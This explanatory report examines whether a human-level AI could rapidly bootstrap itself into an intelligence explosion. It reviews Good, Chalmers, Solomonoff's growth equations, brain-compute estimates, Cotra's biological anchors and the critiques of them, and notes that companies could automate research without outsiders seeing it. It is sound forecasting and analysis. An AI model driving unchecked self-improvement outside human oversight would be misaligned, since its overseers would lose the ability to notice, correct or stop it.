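# Bootstrapping in self-improving AI: whether a human-level system could rapidly improve itself, and how to tell early

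## What does it mean for an AI to bootstrap itself?

An AI system bootstraps itself when it uses its own abilities to produce better versions of itself, with little outside help. The name comes from the old joke about a man lifting himself by his own bootstraps, which is impossible. The AI version is more plausible because people write and improve AI programs mostly by thinking, and a program that could do that kind of thinking could in principle take over the work.

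The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines, once begun, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and his former colleague, the British mathematician Irving John Good, described machines designing better machines in 1959. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists both among the early statements. The version people still cite is a short passage in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of that article sets out a theory of how the brain works, and Good guessed in it that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The passage defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, those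 machines could do the same again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the middle step in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that if people build a machine more intelligent than any of them, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and so can its successor.

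This gives a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, if each one builds the better successor it is able to build, but it doesn't determine how large the improvements are. If a machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the last, the machines keep improving forever but none reaches 120. An intelligence explosion requires further assumptions about the size of each step and how long it takes, and most of the later argument is about those assumptions.

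### From human level upwards

Good's machine starts out better than every human designer. The bootstrap argument starts with a human-level system, one that can do intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as a skilled person. (Chalmers instead sets the bar at the average human, who can't do AI research.) A system that only equals its designers has no advantage over them in talent, so Good's reasoning alone doesn't show how it could surpass them. But its owners can copy it, which gives it an advantage in numbers and speed. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper with authors from universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems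 cost about as much to run as today's.

Recursive self-improvement is a broader term than bootstrapping. It means a repeated process in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor. Writers disagree about how much the AI must contribute. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) includes cases where people still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains quickly fade. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human involvement. The process began years ago by Ord's definition but has not yet begun by the newspaper's.

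It is also unclear what counts as the "self" in self-improvement, a problem Salvaggio (2026) presses in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. When a model writes training code, engineers choose the goals, and a data centre runs the result, the model has had a lot of outside help, but the company as a whole has had much less. Ord avoids the problem by counting both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. This is sensible for studying growth, but it leaves open how much of the improvement loop could run without people.

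Takeoff is the period from human-level to far superhuman AI. The term doesn't imply a particular speed, and a takeoff could last decades. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described a fast one, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

An intelligence explosion, by contrast, is a claim about speed. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on. Chalmers defines it partly by its endpoint, as a rapid rise to superintelligence, though he allows decades for each step. A burst that packed five years of progress into three months and then stalled slightly above human level would meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not Chalmers's. A forty-year climb to superintelligence might meet Chalmers's definition without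 ever compressing years of progress into months.

### Steady, rising and explosive progress

Exponential growth only means growth by the same percentage in each period, so every doubling takes as long as the one before. Money in a savings account at a fixed interest rate grows this way, though people often call any exponential curve an explosion.

The percentage growth rate can itself rise. In Ord's example, a measure of AI ability grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would eventually outgrow any exponential, but many rising rates settle at a new level. An explosion, in the sense above, requires the rate to rise so much that years of progress at the old pace happen in months.

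The table shows how many months each doubling of some measure would take, starting from a pace of one doubling every two years. The first two columns of figures are invented for illustration.

| Doubling | Steady exponential | Rate rises, then levels off | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| 3rd | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| 4th | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| 5th | 24 | 12 | 1.5 |
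| All five | 120 | 80 | 46.5 |

The explosion column follows an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that both Chalmers and Ord retell. It assumes that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, but the programs then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total approaches 48 months as the doublings continue, so on paper the speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. That is physically impossible, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it. The striking result is that the fifth doubling takes only about six weeks.

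Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones, from Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines. He separates them because making a designer faster doesn't make it more intelligent, and either explosion could happen without the other.

Growth can also speed up without a feedback loop. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. Much of this rise came from a change in the companies' shares of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share grew. As for AI ability itself, The Indian Express reports that METR, an independent research organisation, found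 that Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. That roughly matches the middle column, two years of progress in one, though the rate may not last.

A loop could also speed progress up tenfold and then hold it at that pace, as Ord points out, so people would get a decade of advances every year even though progress had stopped accelerating. All of this assumes a measure on which "doubling" means something. The same progress in chess programs is roughly linear in Elo, the standard rating system for players, but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed scale for intelligence in general, so a claim that AI progress is exponential is incomplete without a stated measure.

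### Training a model and running it

Compute means either computing work, measured in total arithmetic operations, or computing capacity, measured in operations per second. AI companies use it to train models, run them, and test research ideas in experiments.

Training creates a model by running a program that works through an enormous body of text or practice tasks and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs improve. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. The company pays for training once per model, but it pays to run the finished model every time it is used. Each use costs very little, but the total grows with the number of copies and how long each one works.

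As a rule of thumb, training the networks behind today's language models takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Running them takes about two per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 trillion trillion operations. Each token it later writes takes 200 billion, so the computation used for training could instead generate 30 trillion tokens. If training took three months, the same machines could spend the next three months running nearly 400,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, but even a tenth as many copies would be a very large research staff.

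"Enough hardware" can mean enough to run a human-level system if you already had the software, or enough to train one. These two amounts of hardware can become available years apart, so anyone arguing from hardware needs to specify which they mean.

Better software can reduce these computing requirements without new hardware. An algorithm that halves the operations needed for each token, for example, lets the same machines run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues also count better data, code and research methods as software advances. Good (1962), writing about programs that played draughts and proved simple theorems, judged that better programming techniques were speeding up the work even more than better computers were.

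Software's main advantage in a feedback loop is speed. A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. This difference motivates the idea of a software-only explosion, in which AI improves rapidly through better algorithms, data and methods while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all of the research, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. However, a hundred times more workers might not produce anything close to a hundred times more progress.

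### The argument in four premises

The bootstrap argument, taken apart, needs four things to be true:

1. When hardware suffices, human-level software soon follows.
2. A human-level system can do AI research.
3. Its improvements outpace the rising difficulty of further ones.
4. No outside input, such as data or experiments, limits it.

If they all hold, then soon after computers become powerful enough, AI passes quickly from human level to far beyond it. This also assumes, as Chalmers does in his own version, that nothing intervenes, whether a disaster, a lack of interest or a decision to prevent it.

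Only the premise about hardware sets a date for the explosion. If it is false and the other premises are true, the explosion still comes once somebody finds the right software, but hardware trends can't be used to predict when. Chalmers held a similar view in 2010. He thought software was the bottleneck and hardware trends were a poor guide, but he still took the explosion seriously. We can test this premise by looking at the early hardware forecasts and what happened as computers surpassed them, which come next.

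The definition above includes the ability to do AI research, but real systems develop abilities unevenly. One might write excellent code and be hopeless at choosing what to investigate. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the things that could slow the loop. Evidence about whether AI systems can do AI research comes from giving them research work and checking the results.

The premise about difficulty concerns whether an automated research workforce can grow faster than discoveries get harder. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour as the easy discoveries ran out. The same could happen in AI research. Each discovery enlarges the automated workforce, but the loop speeds up only if this growth outpaces the rising difficulty. Economists express this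 balance in a single growth equation. Their growth models bear on this premise, as do the programs that tried to improve themselves in earlier decades and stalled.

Even a brilliant system may need outside inputs to find out whether its ideas work. These could include experiments on a limited stock of chips, data it doesn't have, or training runs that last months regardless of any new ideas in the meantime. Ord and Salvaggio both use the example of a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. Ord treats it as a textbook case of feedback, with the volume climbing at every pass. Salvaggio focuses on how the content of the signal breaks down into noise, and concludes that a closed loop needs fresh and varied input. Both descriptions of the microphone are right, and which one fits AI research depends on how much the system can learn from its own tests. The possible bottlenecks bear on both this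 premise and how fast a transition could run.

Even if all four premises are true, outsiders might notice an explosion late, because companies use their newest systems internally first and, as Chan and colleagues observe, could automate much of their research without anyone outside seeing it. Outsiders could also think they see an explosion when none is happening. In the first two rows of the table, the second doubling takes 18 months or 12, and these are hard to tell apart on a noisy measure. Ord shows more generally that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, growth measured over a limited period can count as evidence but can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. So even someone who has made up their mind about the premises still needs to ask what early signs would look like, and whether the measurements from AI companies in 2025 and 2026 contain any.

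## Why was self-improvement expected to be easy once hardware sufficed?

In the early 1970s the usual view in AI was that computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote that existing machines could support it, and joked that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. His student Hans Moravec, who was trying to make a computer see in stereo, disagreed. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time, so matching a whole nervous system was much further out of reach.

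Some researchers blamed AI's earlier failures on slow machines, so they expected faster ones to bring progress. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI research had "marked time" for thirty years. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) because research groups bought cheaper and cheaper machines. After 1990, the power available to a single program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. On this reading, the thirty years of poor results are weak evidence of how hard the software is, since hardly anyone had tried it on an adequate machine. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, drew the same conclusion.

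### From the retina to the whole brain

To estimate what an adequate machine would be, Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its job is well understood, and robot-vision programs do something similar. His calculation runs as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
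3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, which scales by volume. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead would multiply by only 1,000 and give 10¹². Both methods assume that the rest of the brain is about as easy to imitate as a layer that detects edges.

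To check his estimate of the brain's computing power, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but he had no measurement of it, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible.

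Bostrom compared Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second with his own, which he got by counting signals. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and 100 signals a second per synapse at 5 bits a signal, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He treated his figure as an upper bound and Moravec's as close to a lower bound. His is a thousand times higher because counting signals includes all the duplicates, and the brain seems to have many, since large pools of neurons often fire together so that their signal can be detected above the noise. Moravec counted only the operations an efficient program would need to do the useful work of a group of about a thousand neurons. But somebody has to know what the group does to write that program, so using a less powerful machine requires a better understanding of the brain.

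The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later made a much more careful attempt. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- Modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a range he finds plausible. It is wide because the uncertain factors multiply. If a synapse carries one signal a second where Bostrom assumed 100, the total falls a hundredfold. If each signal takes 100 operations where he assumed 5, it rises twentyfold.
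- Scaling up from a part that computers can already imitate is Moravec's method. Carlsmith gives it less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal neurons also point to higher numbers.
- Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough at body temperature to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This method gives an upper limit, so its result lies far above the others.
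- The brain's internal communication capacity might also be informative, but Carlsmith did not vet estimates of this kind.

Joe Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed below 10%. Neither figure is a minimum, because a program could work differently from a brain and might need less computation.

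### The same estimates in chips

Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the arithmetic that AI uses. Newer chips are a few times faster, so the counts below are somewhat high for the latest hardware.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of plausible range | 10¹³ | 0.01 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
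| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Bostrom's ceiling, and the high end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 |

By Moravec's figures, matching the brain takes far more chips for memory than for arithmetic. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the machine would need 1,250 chips for memory but only a tenth of one for arithmetic. Carlsmith warns that his estimates assume the machine has enough memory and can move data quickly enough.

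The table also leaves out training. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to classify one picture.

### Where the software was to come from

These forecasters all thought a fast computer would need a program to become intelligent, but they had different ideas about who or what would supply it.

Moravec expected machines to learn most of what they needed. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs weighed so many possibilities that learning methods set the parameters better than overworked programmers could. Software for reading printed text had made the same shift. More computing power therefore left less for people to work out. He expected supercomputers to pass 10¹⁴ instructions a second within about a decade, but thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine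 to imitating one person. He cared more about when such power would cost about $1,000, which he put in the 2020s.

Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, which researchers could copy without understanding everything else about it. His best evidence was the flexibility of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When experimenters rerouted visual nerves into the hearing region of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. If one patch of cortex can learn to do what another does, there may be one general method to discover instead of hundreds of special ones. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. He expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, with AI laboratories up to ten years behind. In a 2008 postscript, he gave superintelligence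 less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also relied on copying the brain, and was more confident about the timetable. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. In his book of the same year, as reconstructed in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", but observed that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. He concluded that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. Doubling the resolution of a scan may not double our understanding of the brain, however, and AI Impacts points out that he never converts this progress into years of work remaining, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

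The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was less sure how anyone would write the program. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this largely on the hardware trend. He did not estimate the brain's computing power himself, but reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match it in ten to forty years, while a minority thought single neurons might be so powerful that computers were still ten billion times too weak. Because he expected the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", he thought success would come only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains.

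Ray Solomonoff relied on hardware least. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he saw the lack of a general theory of problem solving as the main bottleneck. He thought developing one could take 1 to 50 years, and much more likely 2 to 25. He complained that too few people were working on it because commercial AI had lured away many bright graduate students. Once the theory existed, he estimated it would take perhaps five or ten years to build machines that could read English and usefully work on improving themselves, then a few more to reach human-level ability in fields such as mathematics and science. Cheap hardware would matter mostly after that, because it would determine how many copies people could afford.

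### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In Solomonoff's original argument, people buy machine researchers who gradually join the human ones, whereas the simplified version has computers designing computers from the start. He guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve about every four years. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equivalent to the world's computer scientists, would then cost $100 billion in 1985 but only $100 million in 2025. At the 2025 price, spending $10 million a year would add the equivalent of a tenth of that research community each time.

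Let *c* be the size of the community, people and machines together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Solomonoff's model has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the upper equation, *R* is the yearly spending, here 0.1, which buys more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the lower one, the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173 so that the original community doubles *x* every four years. Once there are as many machine researchers as human ones, *c* is 2 and *x* doubles every two years.

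With these numbers, the community takes about 5.3 years to double, then 2.8, then 1.4, then 0.7, and so on. The intervals add up to about 11 years, at which point *c* becomes infinite. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations break down, and claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time, which in the model happens about six weeks before *c* becomes infinite. He compared the effect on society to receiving a century of inventions, from relativity to the digital computer, in one year.

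Spending has surprisingly little influence on the result. Cutting it to a tenth delays the infinity to a little over 21 years, and multiplying it by ten brings the infinity forward to under five. The result depends mainly on computing continuing to get cheaper, and Solomonoff admitted that, beyond the technologies then in sight, he expected this only on faith based on past performance. The lower equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however many of the easy discoveries they have already made.

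In this loop, machine researchers speed up progress by making computers cheaper. Bostrom's loop is more direct, with AIs helping to build better AIs. He added that an AI would think twice as fast every time processor speed doubled, even if nobody improved its software. Vinge expected a runaway, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it began. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who would use their abilities to become more intelligent still. He later dated the singularity, his term for a rupture in human history caused by such rapid change, to 2045.

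Moravec's article compares progress to water rising over a landscape of human skills and describes no such runaway. The water had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess, and he expected it to cover the highest peaks, such as social interaction, within another half century.

### Many designs, and one that is known to work

All these dates depend on guesses about theory or neuroscience. The argument is stronger if it relies on neither, and these texts already contain what is needed to make it that way.

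Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything. There is also some reason to think the instructions for building them are short. Moravec put the human genome at a few billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. An insect's genome is perhaps a tenth as long, but the human brain has a million times as many neurons. The genome can't list all their connections, so most of the wiring has to come from repeated structures and from learning. Bostrom added that human ancestors pulled ahead of other apes too quickly for evolution to have developed much elaborate new machinery.

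Even a short recipe could still take forever to find, because the number of possible designs grows enormously with their complexity. Hall (2007) argued in *Self-improving AI* that evolution faced the same difficulty and by that logic should have got stuck at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall concluded that some technique must keep the search manageable, and thought it likely that programmers could adapt it.

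Cheap hardware would let more people search for good ideas by trial and error. At Solomonoff's 1985 price, $100 million buys ten brain-scale machines, and their owners would be careful about what they try. At Moravec's price of $1,000, the same money buys 100,000, and graduate students could test ideas that a funding committee would reject. Chess programs had improved in much this way, and the builders of Deep Blue didn't need to work out how a grandmaster thinks. Moravec attributes the improvement to a handful of good ideas found by trial and error, along with a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that the machines could explore.

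In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to matter, and pointed out that if progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, the field should give supercomputers to a few people and fire everyone else. A search by trial and error needs many people using large machines, which is a good reason to watch the price of a brain-scale computer instead of the speed of the fastest one. Even if nearly all the designs failed, the owners of one that worked could copy it onto the machines that had been running the failures and set the copies to work on the next design.

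## Does enough hardware mean the transition is near?

Early forecasters predicted computer speeds better than they predicted AI. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but he grants that Moravec was nearly right about the hardware and says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. On the standard supercomputer benchmark, they reached it in 2002. The table shows when the fastest machine first passed each estimate on that benchmark.

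| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Year reached | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2002 | A chess program drew a match with the world champion |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2005 | Five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 2011 | IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| Bostrom's upper bound, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | 2018 | Programs beat the best Go players, and language models wrote passable paragraphs |

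Nobody had a human-level program to run on any of these machines. Moravec was also right that 10¹⁴ operations a second would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s: by 2020 a $700 graphics card for gamers could do about that many of the low-precision operations AI uses. (Kurzweil did worse on prices. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2023, roughly a hundred times too much.)

This record counts against the claim that human-level software follows within a few years of brain-equivalent hardware. If 10¹⁴ operations per second was enough, the software is already some twenty years late. The delay shrinks to eight years if the requirement is 10¹⁷, the high end of Carlsmith's plausible range, and if it is near 10²¹, which he thinks unlikely, the early machines were too slow. We therefore can't tell from the dates alone whether the software or the hardware was lacking. Some forecasts, including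 Kurzweil's 2029 and Vinge's 2030, also haven't expired. If human-level AI does arrive around 2030, Moravec's first forecast will have been twenty years early, a modest error given that nobody in 1988 knew how to build the technology.

### Enough to run, too little to train

The estimates in the table are for running a mind, and creating one takes far more computation. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the machine that passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, could in principle have run a language model with 100 billion parameters at 500 tokens a second, and it had plenty of memory to hold one. But training that model on 10 trillion tokens would have taken it 1,900 years. The hardware of 2005 could therefore have run a program that would have astonished AI researchers, but it was far too slow to create that program.

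For a human-level system, the gap between the computing needed for training and for running could be wider. Tom Davidson, who models AI progress, gives an example (retold on the blog Astral Codex Ten) in which training the system takes 10³² operations and running it takes 10¹⁶ operations per second. A computer just fast enough to run it would need about 300 million years to train it.

The 1,900 years also assume modern methods. In 2005 nobody had the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Programmers usually find a way to do something before they find an efficient way, so the first program with a new ability tends to waste most of the computing power it uses. Hall remarked in 2007 that the hardware existed and the software did not. He was right about the hardware needed to run a mind, but the hardware needed to discover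 one by training was still far off.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered the compute needed to train a model instead of the compute needed to run one. She asked when some project could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on impact, so it doesn't exactly match human level. She split the question into how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and when anyone could pay for it, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *Grokking bioanchors* (2022).

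To estimate the amount of computation needed, she treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into "training" it. Because "training" a brain could mean several things, she weighted six answers, called anchors, and reserved 10% for the chance that all six are much too low.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
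| Lifetime | A machine learns about as efficiently as a child growing to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks last from minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks last from days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
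| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the closest to Moravec's reasoning. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ in that time. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because artificial systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She was right to adjust it upward, since Google's language model PaLM, published in 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and was not as capable as a 32-year-old.

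The neural-network anchors differ in what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. If the task is to predict the next word, a second's worth of text will do. If the task is to run a research project, it may take months of work to produce a single score. The cost of training is therefore

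operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

and making each example a thousand times longer multiplies the bill accordingly. Cotra considered this horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

Ajeya Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed to train a transformative model every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Combining these assumptions with her estimates of the compute needed gave about an 8% chance that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

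Two years later, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median to about 2040, mainly because of a bootstrap argument. She had been picturing an AI that could do most scientific work, but now thought one that could do most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly help produce the remaining capabilities.

### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky thinks Cotra repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. In his article, an invented dialogue between himself and the forecasters, he argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed neatly. Moravec extrapolated that graph and used the brain's computing power as the requirement, but the brain shows only how much evolution needed, and evolution's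 methods were unlike any engineer's.

Yudkowsky points out that brains run on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI should arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. That inference looks silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. They probably use computation just as differently, but we know too little about that difference for the same inference from computing power to look silly.

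He adds that an estimate based on today's methods will probably be too high, because people seldom forget how to do things. Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but assumed they would reduce the compute needed at a steady rate. Yudkowsky tests this assumption against history. At her rate, methods improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using only 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 AI system with fifty times its compute. He doubts that they could have. In 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks more than a few layers deep, and no affordable amount of hardware would have made up for that.

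In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, agrees that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one gigantic run of blind trial and error, and that the calculation leaves out important factors. He uses the calculation to estimate bounds on when transformative AI could arrive. On Cotra's figures, by 2060 somebody could afford almost the largest training run anyone can imagine needing, and researchers would have had forty years to find something cheaper. He would be mildly surprised if nobody had succeeded by then. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about half by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

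An upper limit of this kind holds only if the expensive route it relies on would work. Karnofsky concedes that it may be prohibitively hard to give a model enough attempts at the tasks that matter, or that some tasks can't be learned this way at all. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that a GPT-style model scaled up to brain size would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. If so, the limit would be worthless. Events have favoured Cotra and Karnofsky on this point. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress with scale has mostly stayed regular. It also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. He reasoned that if the current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first.

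The comparison with 20 watts also has a weakness, because AI researchers were never short of electricity in the way they were short of compute. Epoch AI notes that many of the designs behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to use them. Since a lack of compute has repeatedly held the field back, compute is worth watching, even if the brain is a poor guide to how much the field will need.

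### What scaling predicts

The best case for hardware as a signal therefore leaves out the brain. Researchers have found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises, roughly

L = a·C⁻ᵇ

where *L* is the error in predicting the next token, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers measure on small models. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts it by another 11%. A company can fit the curve to cheap models and predict how well an expensive one will do before paying for it. Few technologies allow that. When Epoch AI wrote in 2022, the compute in the largest training runs had also grown about ten billion-fold since 2010, while the best-known measure of algorithmic efficiency had risen 44-fold since 2012, so it was reasonable to think that compute was doing most of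 the work.

But the curve predicts errors on text, and nobody knows how low the error must be before a model can do AI research. Cotra used the human brain to estimate the compute required. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now uses METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time it would take a skilled human. From these, the group estimates how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) it would take to produce an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. This is an improvement because the estimate is based on what AI systems can do, but it still requires extending a trend to tasks longer than any in the data.

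The curve also changes when people train models differently. Cotra had assumed that the amount of training data should grow as the 0.8 power of a model's size. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments showed that it should grow in direct proportion, and readers of Cotra's update disagreed about how this changed the forecast. If a human-level model has to be as large as a brain, it needs more data than she thought, so it arrives later. If it only has to reach a certain level of performance, the new ratio gets it there with less compute, so it arrives sooner. It is odd for a more efficient way to train models to postpone human-level AI. This happens because the model's size is fixed by analogy with the brain, and Yudkowsky's objection is strong on this point.

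### A requirement that keeps falling

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained newer networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012. They found that the most efficient network of 2019 needed only a 44th of the computation. AlexNet's inventors had trained it for five or six days on two gaming cards. If the 2019 network used the chips equally well, the same two cards could have trained it to AlexNet's accuracy in about three hours.

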